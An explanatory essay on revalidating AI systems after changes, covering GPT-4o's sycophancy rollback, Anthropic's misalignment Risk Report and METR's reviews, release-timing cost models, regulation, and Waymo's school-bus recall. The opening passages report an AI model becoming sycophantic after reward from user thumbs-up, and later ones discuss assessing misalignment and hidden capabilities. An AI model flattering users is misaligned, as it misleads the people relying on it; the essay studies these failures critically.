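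OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence available before the launch. Automated test results generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who talk to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and none named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of its launch tests measured it.

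The company had to weigh good numbers against a vague unease about the update. It launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it now calls "the wrong call". The company says only that "we" made the decision, so it's unclear whether the testers had a say.

The good A/B result and the testers' unease were compatible. People tend to like flattery, so the company could expect a good result whether the update was better or just more flattering. Suppose the company initially saw a 10% chance that the update was harmful in this way. If users were equally likely to approve either way, their approval should have left that estimate at 10%. If expert testers say "slightly off" about 60% of such updates and 15% of good ones, their comment should have raised it to 31%. These figures are invented, but they show how a vague remark can be better evidence of a problem than a precise measurement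 of something else.

The release finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company clearly saw the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. The company therefore responded quickly once the fault was visible, but it would have been much slower to respond to a fault that users enjoyed and that did its harm over months.

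OpenAI's explanation of why GPT-4o had become sycophantic changed within a week. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its statement of April 29, said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer account on May 2, which the company called an early assessment, said that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have made the model sycophantic together. One of them rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

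The company then said it would test for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even if they were hard to quantify and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early. In Argyris and Schön's terms, restoring the old model was single-loop learning, and changing what counts as a reason not to launch was double-loop learning. OpenAI wrote its account in the week after the failure, so it describes the company's intentions and contains no evidence that they worked.

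### One verdict for different reasons

People can also agree on a decision while disagreeing about the evidence for it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. It based this conclusion on claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment the company hasn't noticed is very unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent some kinds of harm anyway.

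In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

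The reasons matter as soon as the next model arrives. Imagine two assessors who each multiply three probabilities: that a model is misaligned, that it is capable of causing a catastrophe, and that the safeguards fail. One says 2%, 50% and 10%. The other says 20%, 1% and 50%. Both get 0.1% and sign the same report. If a new model is clearly more capable, so that both now put its chance of being able to cause a catastrophe at 50%, the first assessor's answer is still 0.1%, but the second's is 5%. (Anthropic also relied on limited capabilities, so its real disagreement with METR was less stark than this.)

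A verdict based on a system's limited capability stops being valid as that capability grows, while one based on good training might remain valid. A reader who saw only the word "low" would not know whether to check again in two years or two months.

METR reached a similarly divided conclusion about another part of the report, on the risk that AI could automate research and development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. More access to evidence did not produce agreement. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers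 at both organisations were very uncertain.

### Which remedies have evidence

The simplest remedy is to agree on a decision rule before the results arrive. The plastic-bag company could write down that it will withdraw the new version if any car fails to brake for an animal, or if injuries exceed a certain number. People then have to argue about what is acceptable before they know which position the results support.

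There is good evidence from medicine that registering a trial's main outcome in advance changes conclusions. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large trials of heart treatments funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Registration may not explain the whole fall, because other things changed over the same period, such as the quality of the standard care used for comparison. But it removes an obvious way for researchers to find the result they hoped for.

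However, a rule covers only what its writers foresaw. OpenAI could not have set a limit on sycophancy because it had no test for it. People may also disagree about whether a system has crossed a threshold, as METR and Anthropic did, and a company can change a threshold it set itself. Anthropic lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes in its August report. The update may have been an improvement, but it makes the new result harder to compare with earlier ones.

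Independent review brings in people with less reason to protect earlier decisions. After the McCain collision, the navy at first focused on the crew's mistakes rather than the controls, which the NTSB later drew attention to. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and wrote that it did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. These examples show that outsiders can reach different conclusions, but not that systems become safer as a result, which would be much harder to measure.

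Reviewers also depend on what the company lets them see and publish. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. The company removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR saw far more for the November study, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so other experts can't check how METR weighed it.

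*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. Accountants can audit a company because they broadly agree on how to count money. Without such agreement, an independent reviewer can offer a useful second judgement, but not an audit.

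Recording dissent takes little effort, and it could turn vague objections into evidence. If OpenAI's testers wrote down a probability of serious trouble before each launch, the company would know after 40 launches how well their unease predicted trouble. It could not learn this from memory, because people remember the warnings that came true. However, there seems to be little direct evidence that such records lead to better decisions. Jaffe's objection to the Aegis display is well known today, but it didn't change the display.

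Li and Zhao warn that people may keep quiet about failures if lasting records attach names to them. Amy Edmondson's 1996 study of medication errors in eight hospital units supports this. The better-led units had more recorded errors, apparently because nurses there were more willing to report them, so ranking the units by recorded errors would have penalised the better-led ones.

Aviation has dealt with this by separating reports from punishment. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to discipline them. The regulator also waives some penalties for people who report unintentional violations. NASA has received more than two million reports, so the scheme produces information that people would otherwise have withheld. Its effect on accidents is harder to isolate, since flying became safer for many other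 reasons.

The high-reliability studies support giving people the authority to halt work, but the evidence is mostly observational. This authority works best where stopping does little harm. A pilot who can't land on a carrier usually flies another circuit, while halting a software release may delay urgent fixes and cost money. If ten testers could each stop a release, and each independently objected to 5% of good ones, they would stop about 40% of good releases, and managers would soon start overruling them.

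A company could let any tester or operator pause a release for a day without proof, but require evidence to hold it for longer. In the dog example, a day would be enough to swab the bumper, write down what the operators remember of their three unlogged cases, and set the cars to save some recordings at random.

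## What a revision costs and who bears it

If the swab from the bumper contains dog hair, the self-driving car company has to decide whether to revise its software again. Engineers would spend several weeks collecting pictures of small pale dogs and retraining the vision model. Testers would have to repeat at least some of the validation, and in some countries a regulator would have to approve the result. The control-room operators would have to learn when the new version stops the car. Each car would be off the road while it installed the update. The retrained network might also make mistakes that the old one did not.

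The company pays for a revision immediately, from its own budget. Leaving the fault in place costs it almost nothing at first, and most of the later harm falls on dogs and their owners, and possibly on a toddler in a pale coat. The company pays for that harm only later, through claims or a recall, and only if somebody connects the accidents with the fault.

A revision can also create costs for people who had no say in it. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) imagines a hospital that uses AI systems from several vendors. Before an operation, one system estimates how likely the patient is to die or suffer a major complication. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and alerts staff sooner about those the first system rated high-risk. The first vendor recalibrates its system on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly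 people. But each score now means something slightly different, so the ward system may be using inputs that its vendor never validated. It may start to miss deteriorating patients even though nobody has changed it. The first vendor has a better product to sell, while the hospital or the second vendor has to pay for new tests. They may not be told about the update, in which case they won't know that tests are needed.

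### How often to release

A simple model shows how these costs affect the timing of releases. Suppose that validating a release costs K, whatever the release contains. New faults come to light at a rate of a per week, each does harm worth h per week until the company fixes it, and every release fixes all the faults found since the last one. If releases are T weeks apart, validation costs K/T a week. A fault waits T/2 weeks for the next release on average, so unfixed faults cost ahT/2 a week. The total weekly cost is

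K/T + ahT/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2K/(ah))

Suppose K is $400,000 and a is 2. The department that pays for validation hears about faults mainly through passengers' complaints. It estimates h at $1,000, so it wants a release every 20 weeks. The safety department also counts harm to people outside the cars. It estimates h at $16,000, so it wants a release every 5 weeks.

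| Weeks between releases | Weekly cost if h is $1,000 | Weekly cost if h is $16,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $85,000 | $160,000 |
| 10 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| 20 | $40,000 | $340,000 |
| 52 | $60,000 | $840,000 |

Both departments have done the arithmetic correctly. Because of the square root, a sixteenfold disagreement about harm produces only a fourfold disagreement about timing. A compromise of 10 weeks costs each department just 25% more than its own ideal interval, so they can settle on one without agreeing on h.

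Compromise is less likely when the people harmed aren't in the meeting. Suppose the safety department is right about the $16,000, but only $1,000 of it falls on the company. By releasing every 20 weeks instead of every 5, the company saves $45,000 a week and costs everybody else $225,000. It could choose this schedule even if it judged everything correctly. Liability law and regulation are partly attempts to make such a company count the other $15,000.

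### What the model omits

The model treats all faults as equally harmful, but a serious fault can justify a release of its own. If a fault does $100,000 of harm a week and the next release is ten weeks away, a separate $400,000 release would prevent up to $1 million of harm. The Patriot's timing fault, for which engineers had written a patch before 28 soldiers died, was clearly serious enough to justify a separate release.

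It also assumes that releases only remove faults. Suppose each release introduces one new fault that takes 12 weeks to discover. At $16,000 a week, that fault does $192,000 of harm in that time. This harm is effectively part of the cost of the release, and adding it to K lengthens the best interval from 5 weeks to about 6.

The most serious omission for validation is the evidence a company loses when it bundles changes. If engineers fix two faults a week and release every 20 weeks, each release contains 40 fixes. If hard stops then become more common, any of the 40 could be responsible. Engineers can remove half of the changes, rerun their stored cases, and keep halving, which would find the responsible change in five or six rounds. But this works only if the problem shows up in stored cases and a single change causes it. If the engineers retrained one network on pictures of dogs, bags and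 cardboard boxes together, they have no separate changes to remove.

Releasing every 5 weeks puts only 10 fixes in each release, but with a feedback delay of 12 weeks the releases overlap. Under either schedule, an average of 24 fixes are live but not yet judged. The shorter interval gives engineers more start dates to compare, which helps if the harm appears promptly. The model omits this benefit, so its recommended intervals are probably somewhat too long for a company that wants to learn from its releases as well as fix faults.

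### Why prevention earns little credit

A company can also spend money to make validation cheaper, for example by automating tests. Cutting K from $400,000 to $100,000 would halve both the best interval and the lowest weekly cost. By the safety department's figures, this would save $80,000 a week, so a $2 million project would pay for itself in 25 weeks, compared with 100 weeks by the other department's figures.

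Organisations often neglect such investments even when the return is excellent. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) explains why, drawing on more than a dozen case studies in industries from semiconductors to oil. Managers who need more output can get people to work harder or can improve the process. Improving a simple process takes months, and improving product development can take years. Skipping maintenance, training or documentation frees time immediately, while the process decays only later. Output then falls, pressure rises, and people cut still more of the work that would have prevented the decline. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

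Managers can stay in the trap for years because they draw the wrong lessons from experience. Suppose they need six more hours of productive work per person each week, and they apply pressure. Workers find two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by cutting back on training and process improvement. The managers can't see where the hours came from, so they conclude that the workers had been slacking and that pressure produced six hours of extra effort, three times the real figure. When performance drops months later, they apply more pressure.

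Promotion practices make this worse. The paper's title comes from an engineer at a car company that rewarded people for rescuing projects at the last minute. A project leader in the study admitted to being promoted that way. In one firm, engineers called the weekly progress review the "liars' club" because everyone hid known defects, hoping somebody else's would come out first.

The value of revalidation can easily go unnoticed. A tester who stops a bad release has no accident to point to, so they get less credit than an engineer who works all night to repair one. A team that skips its regression tests gets this month's version out on time, and when the consequences appear several releases later, nobody connects them with the missing tests.

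Repenning and Sterman also describe how Du Pont and a BP refinery escaped the trap. Du Pont, a chemicals company, had been spending 10% to 30% more on maintenance, per dollar of plant value, than the industry's leaders, yet its plants ran 10% to 15% less of the time. It built a simulation game that showed staff that planned maintenance raises costs before it lowers them. Plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993 cut direct maintenance costs by an average of 20%, while costs at 23 comparable plants rose by 7%. At BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but the average time between pump failures eventually increased from 12 months to 58. One team there stopped butane losses that had been costing $1.5 million a year. The repair took two weeks and cost $5,000, and members of the team had known how to do it for eight years.

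The results are impressive, but plants were not assigned to the programme at random, and Lima's staff were working under the threat of closure. Pumps also fail often and visibly, so a sceptical manager could see the benefit within a few years. A developer who invests in preventing rare injuries may never see the benefit so clearly. Even at Du Pont, company-wide cost cutting later took people away from the programme and limited its spread.

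### Defence programmes

In a weapons programme, the cost of a revision is hard to estimate. Tate and Sparrow (2018), in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, trace this to the lack of an engineering theory for autonomy. Engineers know how much traffic a bridge will carry before they build it, so testing only has to confirm that they built what they designed. Nobody can predict from an algorithm and a set of training data how well an autonomous vehicle will perform its mission, so its developers have to experiment.

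In the US system for buying weapons, a programme is supposed to finish experimenting and developing its technology before a decision point called Milestone B, and then engineer a product at a predictable cost. With autonomy, experiments continue after Milestone B, in a phase whose managers and testers are not equipped for them.

Each round of revision also becomes harder to control. Suppose a system sometimes fails to warn its human teammates of a certain threat. The sensors may not have detected the threat, or the software may have misidentified it, rated it unimportant, or wrongly withheld the warning. To find out, testers need to record the software's internal states, which a vendor may resist as an attempt to obtain its trade secrets. A correct diagnosis may still leave several possible repairs. The best one may require changes to the hardware, the software and the way soldiers use the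 system, but programme managers traditionally have no authority over soldiers' training or tactics.

Standard cost estimates work when the tasks are known in advance, but they can't account well for an unknown number of rounds of diagnosis and redesign. Tate and Sparrow therefore expect these estimates always to be too low for autonomous systems. Frequent re-estimates would help, but programmes have strong political and organisational reasons to avoid them. Tate and Sparrow base their argument on how the process works and give no figures for past overruns.

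The version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons then in force based some retesting on the type of change. Once a system had passed its initial operational tests, any change required a regression test of critical safety features. If the change created a new operating state, testers had to examine the system in that state. If it altered how the system moved between states, officials could order new operational tests of the whole system. These rules make sense for software with distinct states, but retraining a neural network can change its behaviour without adding a state.

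### American medical devices

Regulators raise the cost of some changes by requiring approval for them. In the United States, a manufacturer of AI-enabled medical software can submit a plan asking the FDA to approve future changes in advance. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, their likely effects, and the methods for developing, validating and introducing them. The agency reviews the plan together with the device, and once it approves them, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission.

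*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new medical uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

The developers of Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, have updated it under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original device. The developers tested it on a locked set of cases from patients whose data they had not used for training. They also had to show that it was not meaningfully worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients. Combining a fixed target with a comparison to the previous version is a good defence against bio-creep, because a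 series of small declines would eventually take the software below the target.

The FDA finalised the guidance in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025. Few manufacturers have used it. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found approved plans for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of those plans, 72% reported all four elements the study looked for: a list of changes, a protocol for making them, an assessment of their impact, and a way of notifying users.

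Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers remain unidentified. Timing may partly explain the low uptake, because most of the study period came before the final guidance. Some manufacturers may also have no updates in mind. A plan costs money to write and is useful only to a company that can predict what it will want to change, which is difficult when nobody expected the reason for the change.

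### The EU's substantial modifications

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in certain products, to show that the system meets the Act's requirements before they put it on the market. The law treats the system as new, and requires another assessment, after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

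Changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't require a new one, including the effects of continued learning within the limits set there. When a new assessment is required, Schnurr explains, the company need not repeat tests on aspects the modification doesn't affect, according to the European Commission's general guide to product rules.

Under the Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, with all the provider's duties. In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys software that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department then gives the software attendance records and performance reviews so that it can also assess staff for promotion, and adds a feature that analyses videos. The retailer has probably made a substantial modification, so the retailer, not the vendor, would need to pay for the new assessment.

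Other cases are much less clear. The retailer might retrain the software on the past year's applications, or lower the cut-off for the shortlist with a setting the vendor supplied. The vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one. Any of these could change who gets an interview. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the law does not specify how precisely a provider must describe its planned changes. A provider therefore has a reason to describe them broadly, so that fewer later changes count as unplanned.

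The high-risk rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products, instead of from August 2026, according to the trade association Leaseurope. The law firm Cooley reports that the law postponing them took effect on July 27, 2026. In June, the Commission was still preparing guidance on substantial modifications. Companies do not have to apply the threshold yet, so there can be no record of what it costs.

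### Vehicle software

Countries that apply the UN's vehicle regulations have had rules on software updates for longer. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) came into force in January 2021. It is part of type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle model before the manufacturer can sell it. The authority also certifies the manufacturer's process for managing updates, for at most three years, according to the engineering company Intecs Solutions (2021).

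The manufacturer must then assess for itself whether each update, installed in a workshop or over the air, affects the existing approval or requires an extension of it, according to the software supplier itemis. An update to the music player would normally need no new approval, while one that changes the brakes might. According to Haldex's *What is R156?*, the manufacturer must also keep a full history of its updates and give the authorities evidence for approvals, recalls and inspections.

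This makes routine updates cheap, but it relies on the manufacturer to recognise when an update isn't routine. If engineers classify a retrained vision model as a minor improvement, the authority may not examine it until something goes wrong.

On June 24, 2026, the same UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. It requires manufacturers to present a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and to run a safety management system, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). How it will treat updates is less settled, since "system updates and thresholds" was still on a list of topics for further work in May, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles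 instead of seeking type approval, so an American driverless-taxi company can generally release new software without federal approval.

### Delayed fixes and easy updates

Approval can delay changes that would make a system safer. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) reports that regulators have sometimes taken more than a year to approve an AI-enabled device, and that manufacturers then have to submit further requests as they update it. In the release model, with the safety department's figures, limiting releases to one a year would raise the weekly cost from $160,000 to $840,000. An approval fee can also cause delay. If it raised the cost of each release from $400,000 to $1.6 million, the best interval between releases would double from 5 weeks to 10.

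A high threshold also changes what companies submit. They may leave small faults unfixed, save up dozens of changes for one application, or split a large change into pieces that each fall below the threshold. Combining changes makes it harder to isolate the effect of each one, and splitting a change can hide its full effect from the regulator.

An update can meet every condition for easy release and still do harm. In Schnurr's hospital, the vendor's recalibration was part of a plan agreed in advance and improved the vendor's own system, but the plan did not cover the ward alarms that depended on that system. An advance plan also requires the regulator to judge the manufacturer's test methods before there are any results, and then to rely on the manufacturer to apply them honestly.

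Regulators who weigh these risks are also blamed unevenly for their mistakes. If they approve an update that kills someone, investigators will trace the approval to them, but if they delay a fix for six months, the people hurt in the meantime will seem to be victims of the original fault. This gives regulators a reason to be too slow, just as a company that bears little of the harm has a reason to test too little.

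Separating the urgent step from the permanent repair removes part of the conflict. The company in the plastic-bag example could stop sending cars past the dog park today with hardly any new evidence, because this only restricts what the cars do. It could then fully validate a retrained vision model without endangering dogs on that street in the meantime. Restoring an earlier version is also quick, though it brings back that version's faults. Neither option helps when people depend on the service, as they might on a hospital alarm.

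### Matching the checks to the change

Several proposals from 2026 aim to make the amount of revalidation depend on what a change does. Schnurr wants the Commission to publish examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial, sorted by whether they occur in the model, the tools and data around it, safeguards such as filters, or the arrangements for human oversight. Routine updates would stay below the threshold. Regulators could periodically check the combined effect of small updates to stop them from adding up to a large one, though Schnurr notes this would add to companies' costs. The think tank that published the paper, CERRE, received support or input for the project from members including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a lenient threshold. The periodic check is still a sound idea because it catches a gradual decline without slowing each update.

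Pittorino and Roveri (2026), in *From Edge AI to Adaptive Edge AI*, approach the problem from the engineering side. They write about AI on small devices with limited power, and separate the cost of running a system from the cost of changing it:

C_total = C_run + C_chg

Some researchers argue that an update is worthwhile only if the performance it restores exceeds its cost. They therefore favour the smallest repair that works, such as recalibrating a sensor or replacing one module, over retraining everything, and want developers to report side effects on cases the repair was not meant to affect. The costs they consider are energy and computing time, but their argument is stronger if revalidation is included, because a small repair may leave more of the old evidence valid. They also acknowledge that a targeted repair requires finding the cause of the fault, which is a largely unsolved problem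 when several causes could produce the same symptoms.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots and similar machines, starts from a stricter position than the EU's guide, which lets a company keep its old results for anything a change did not affect. The survey ties every safety claim to one configuration, task and environment, and holds that evidence cannot be presumed valid after a material change. In practice, both positions depend on knowing what a change has affected, which is hard to judge from the size of an edit to a neural network.

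Scaling the checks to each release's measured effect would be safer. Suppose the plastic-bag company runs a broad automatic screen on every release for $40,000. If the screen finds no unexpected differences, which happens 80% of the time, the company spends $60,000 on further tests. Otherwise it runs the full $400,000 validation. The average cost of a release falls from $400,000 to $168,000. By the safety department's figures, the best interval between releases falls from 5 weeks to just over 3.

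The saving depends on how much the screen misses. If 1 release in 50 passes the screen with a fault that full validation would have caught, and such a fault does $10 million of harm, the expected loss is $200,000 per release. Including that loss raises the cost of a release to $368,000 and cancels most of the $232,000 saved on tests. The company would still keep the full $232,000, while people outside it would bear most of the expected loss.

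## A case followed through: Waymo's school bus fixes, 2025 to 2026

In the autumn of 2025, a software revision that Waymo had judged fit for release put schoolchildren in Atlanta and Austin, Texas, at risk. The company's driverless taxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. A school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign during these stops, and drivers must wait until it has finished. No collision is known to have resulted. Waymo corrected its software within two months, but violations continued, and a year later federal officials were still asking whether the correction had worked.

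### A revision that caused the fault

Waymo designs its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this behavior caused problems at school buses only after a release dated August 20, 2025, which changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that release, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software classified the car as blocking the bus. A change to one part of the software caused harm through another, the kind of entanglement that Sculley and colleagues described. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July, before the fault existed, so those miles could not have revealed it.

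The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On September 22, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued past the bus's stop sign. Waymo later identified this as the first known case. On the same day in Atlanta, a car pulled out of a side street, stopped, and then drove around the front of a bus, close to children who were getting off. A phone video of the Atlanta incident spread widely, and NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) opened a federal inquiry on October 17, when the agency had only that one incident on file. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency judged earlier similar incidents highly likely.

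Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while analysing a rise in such events. On October 30, a safety committee decided to release a fix without waiting for the next scheduled update. Waymo installed it in stages from November 5 to November 17, eight weeks after the first known case.

### Two dates for one fix

Accounts differ on when Waymo told the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) about the fix. The district's November 20 letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), refers to a November 5 letter in which Waymo said that certain updates were in place. But the rollout only began that day. Community Impact reports that Waymo told the district on November 17 that the rollout was finished.

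The difference matters because the district complained that five of the 19 violations had happened after the first letter, and concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". The latest of the 19 happened on November 14, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. All five therefore happened during the rollout, when some or all of the cars involved may still have had the old software. These violations are good evidence that Waymo reassured the district too early, but weak evidence that the fix had failed.

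The recall has caused similar confusion. Waymo filed it on December 10 for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the November update. The filing formally reported the defect and its remedy, and included no new software. Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo seems to have had "two failed fixes". If he is counting the November update and the December recall, he has counted the same fix twice.

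### How long the evidence took

The first known violation after the rollout came on December 1, two weeks after Waymo finished it. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists three more in December and one on January 12, 2026, and the NTSB has described another on January 14. The total is six known violations in roughly five and a half school weeks, excluding holidays.

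These violations showed that the problem remained, but not whether the fix had reduced it. Before the fix, the district had counted 1.5 violations a week. At that rate, there would have been about eight over the same period, with a 28% chance of six or fewer. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it had seen "material improvement". Its internal records may have supported this, but the district's count as of mid-January was not enough to confirm it.

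The count was also delayed. Between November 18 and 20, the district learned of three more violations, all at least four days old.

Later evidence is more favourable to Waymo. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports that a car passed another Austin bus on March 25, but the company says it has received no citations since that month. By early November, the period without citations included about 20 school weeks, in which Austin alone would have had about 30 violations at the old rate. If Waymo's statement is complete and the district's cameras and police worked as before, the new rate in Austin is below 0.15 violations a week by the rule of three, a tenth of the old rate. That would be a large improvement, but Waymo updates its software often, so a later change may have caused it.

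### More than one cause

In its recall, Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between September 25 and November 14. The district had recorded 19 violations by then. Some of the other seven may have happened earlier, or Waymo may not have matched them to the fault. Some may also have had a different cause. NewsNation describes videos in which the car passed the first of the bus's two stop signs and then braked abruptly beside the bus. This suggests that the car reacted too late, which is a different problem from the recalled fault, where it stopped and then drove on.

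Some violations may also have happened before the August release. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. The correction could have removed the recalled fault completely and left other faults in place. Waymo also included other changes to behaviour around school buses in the same release, so even a clear improvement would not have shown which change produced it.

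In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Waymo said it was collecting data on light patterns and conditions, which suggests that it was now concerned about recognising a bus's signals. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's head of transportation, told School Transportation News that "another two or three violations" followed (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). The session could show how the lights appear on a car's cameras, but not how the car would behave in moving traffic.

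The January 12 incident also had a cause outside the software. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. An empty Waymo car approached a bus from the opposite direction on East Oltorf Street and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car had passed, the worker answered "No". The Waymo car drove on while the bus's stop signs were still out, and the car behind it followed.

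The remote worker answered wrongly, and the car might otherwise have stayed stopped. But Waymo had also designed the system so that one wrong answer could send a correctly stopped car forward. The company could train its remote staff better, put each question to two people, or program the car to keep waiting while its camera images still appear to show an active school bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

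Testing the new software on recordings might not have revealed this problem, since the car stopped and sent remote staff a sensible question. To validate the service, Waymo has to test the software and the remote staff together. Suppose its cars send this question 200 times a week and workers wrongly answer "no" 1% of the time. On average, two cars a week would then pass a bus illegally, even if the software worked correctly.

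### What the bus cameras miss

The violations in Austin were discovered because all 519 of the school district's buses carry cameras. Software flags a possible violation, staff at the camera company BusPatrol review the footage, and district police decide whether to send a citation to the vehicle's owner. Any of these steps can miss a real violation, but the system checks every bus on every school day.

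Few other places have shown anything comparable. Koopman notes that reports from Atlanta depend on someone catching a violation as it happens. The Los Angeles school district told Blad that it had no documented violations around its buses, and other districts did not reply. A district without cameras could truthfully report no documented violations even if many had occurred.

News reports mention 19 violations in Austin and six to nine in Atlanta, but the public record may omit many others. If a tenth of Waymo's driving in autumn 2025 was in Austin, and Austin's streets were typical, the 19 violations there would imply roughly 190 across the fleet in the same weeks.

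Waymo has its own recordings from every city, and its field monitoring found the September 22 case without a citation. But to search those recordings for cars that passed an active school bus, the company needs software or a person to recognise that the bus was active. A car that misreads the flashing lights may log an ordinary drive past a parked bus, whereas bus cameras don't depend on how the car interpreted the lights.

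### What "a majority" after the fix means

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy was adequate. It covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles and replaces the October 2025 inquiry. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) cites the opening document, RQ26006, as saying that "a majority" of the incidents the agency had identified happened after November 17, 2025. NHTSA kept the total number of incidents and the number reported by Waymo confidential.

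This shows that cars kept passing school buses after the remedy, but it gives little evidence of whether they did so more or less often, because the periods before and after differ in length and in the amount of driving. Suppose NHTSA found 40 incidents in the eight weeks before the rollout ended, when the fleet was driving two million miles a week, and 60 in 30 later school weeks at three million miles a week. Most of the incidents would have followed the fix, but the rate would have fallen 73%, from 2.5 to 0.67 per million miles.

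Publicity may also have changed what people reported. By December, school police, journalists and NHTSA were all looking for Waymo cars near buses, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January, so people were probably more likely to notice an incident than in September. Publicity may also have led districts to review old footage and find earlier cases, which would raise the count for earlier months instead.

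NHTSA's finding suggests that the filters kept some incidents out of Austin's public list. Among the Austin violations with public dates, 19 occurred before the rollout ended and seven after it, the reverse of the pattern NHTSA found. If NHTSA's count includes all 19, it must also include at least 20 incidents from after the fix, and at least 13 of those are missing from the public list. But NHTSA may have counted differently. Bot Mutiny found only eight citations from the Austin district in the opening document and could not explain the difference.

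The finding also does not show that the recalled fault persisted. If a remote worker's error caused an incident, it counts towards the majority even if the software no longer tries to avoid blocking buses. NHTSA says the query will determine what caused the later incidents and whether the remedy was adequate, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

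### Better or worse than human drivers

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that the cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" and perform better around school buses than human drivers do. Koopman puts their record at "perhaps 10x worse", which he calls a back-of-the-envelope estimate, but his post doesn't show the calculation. Waymo's public statements don't give a rate.

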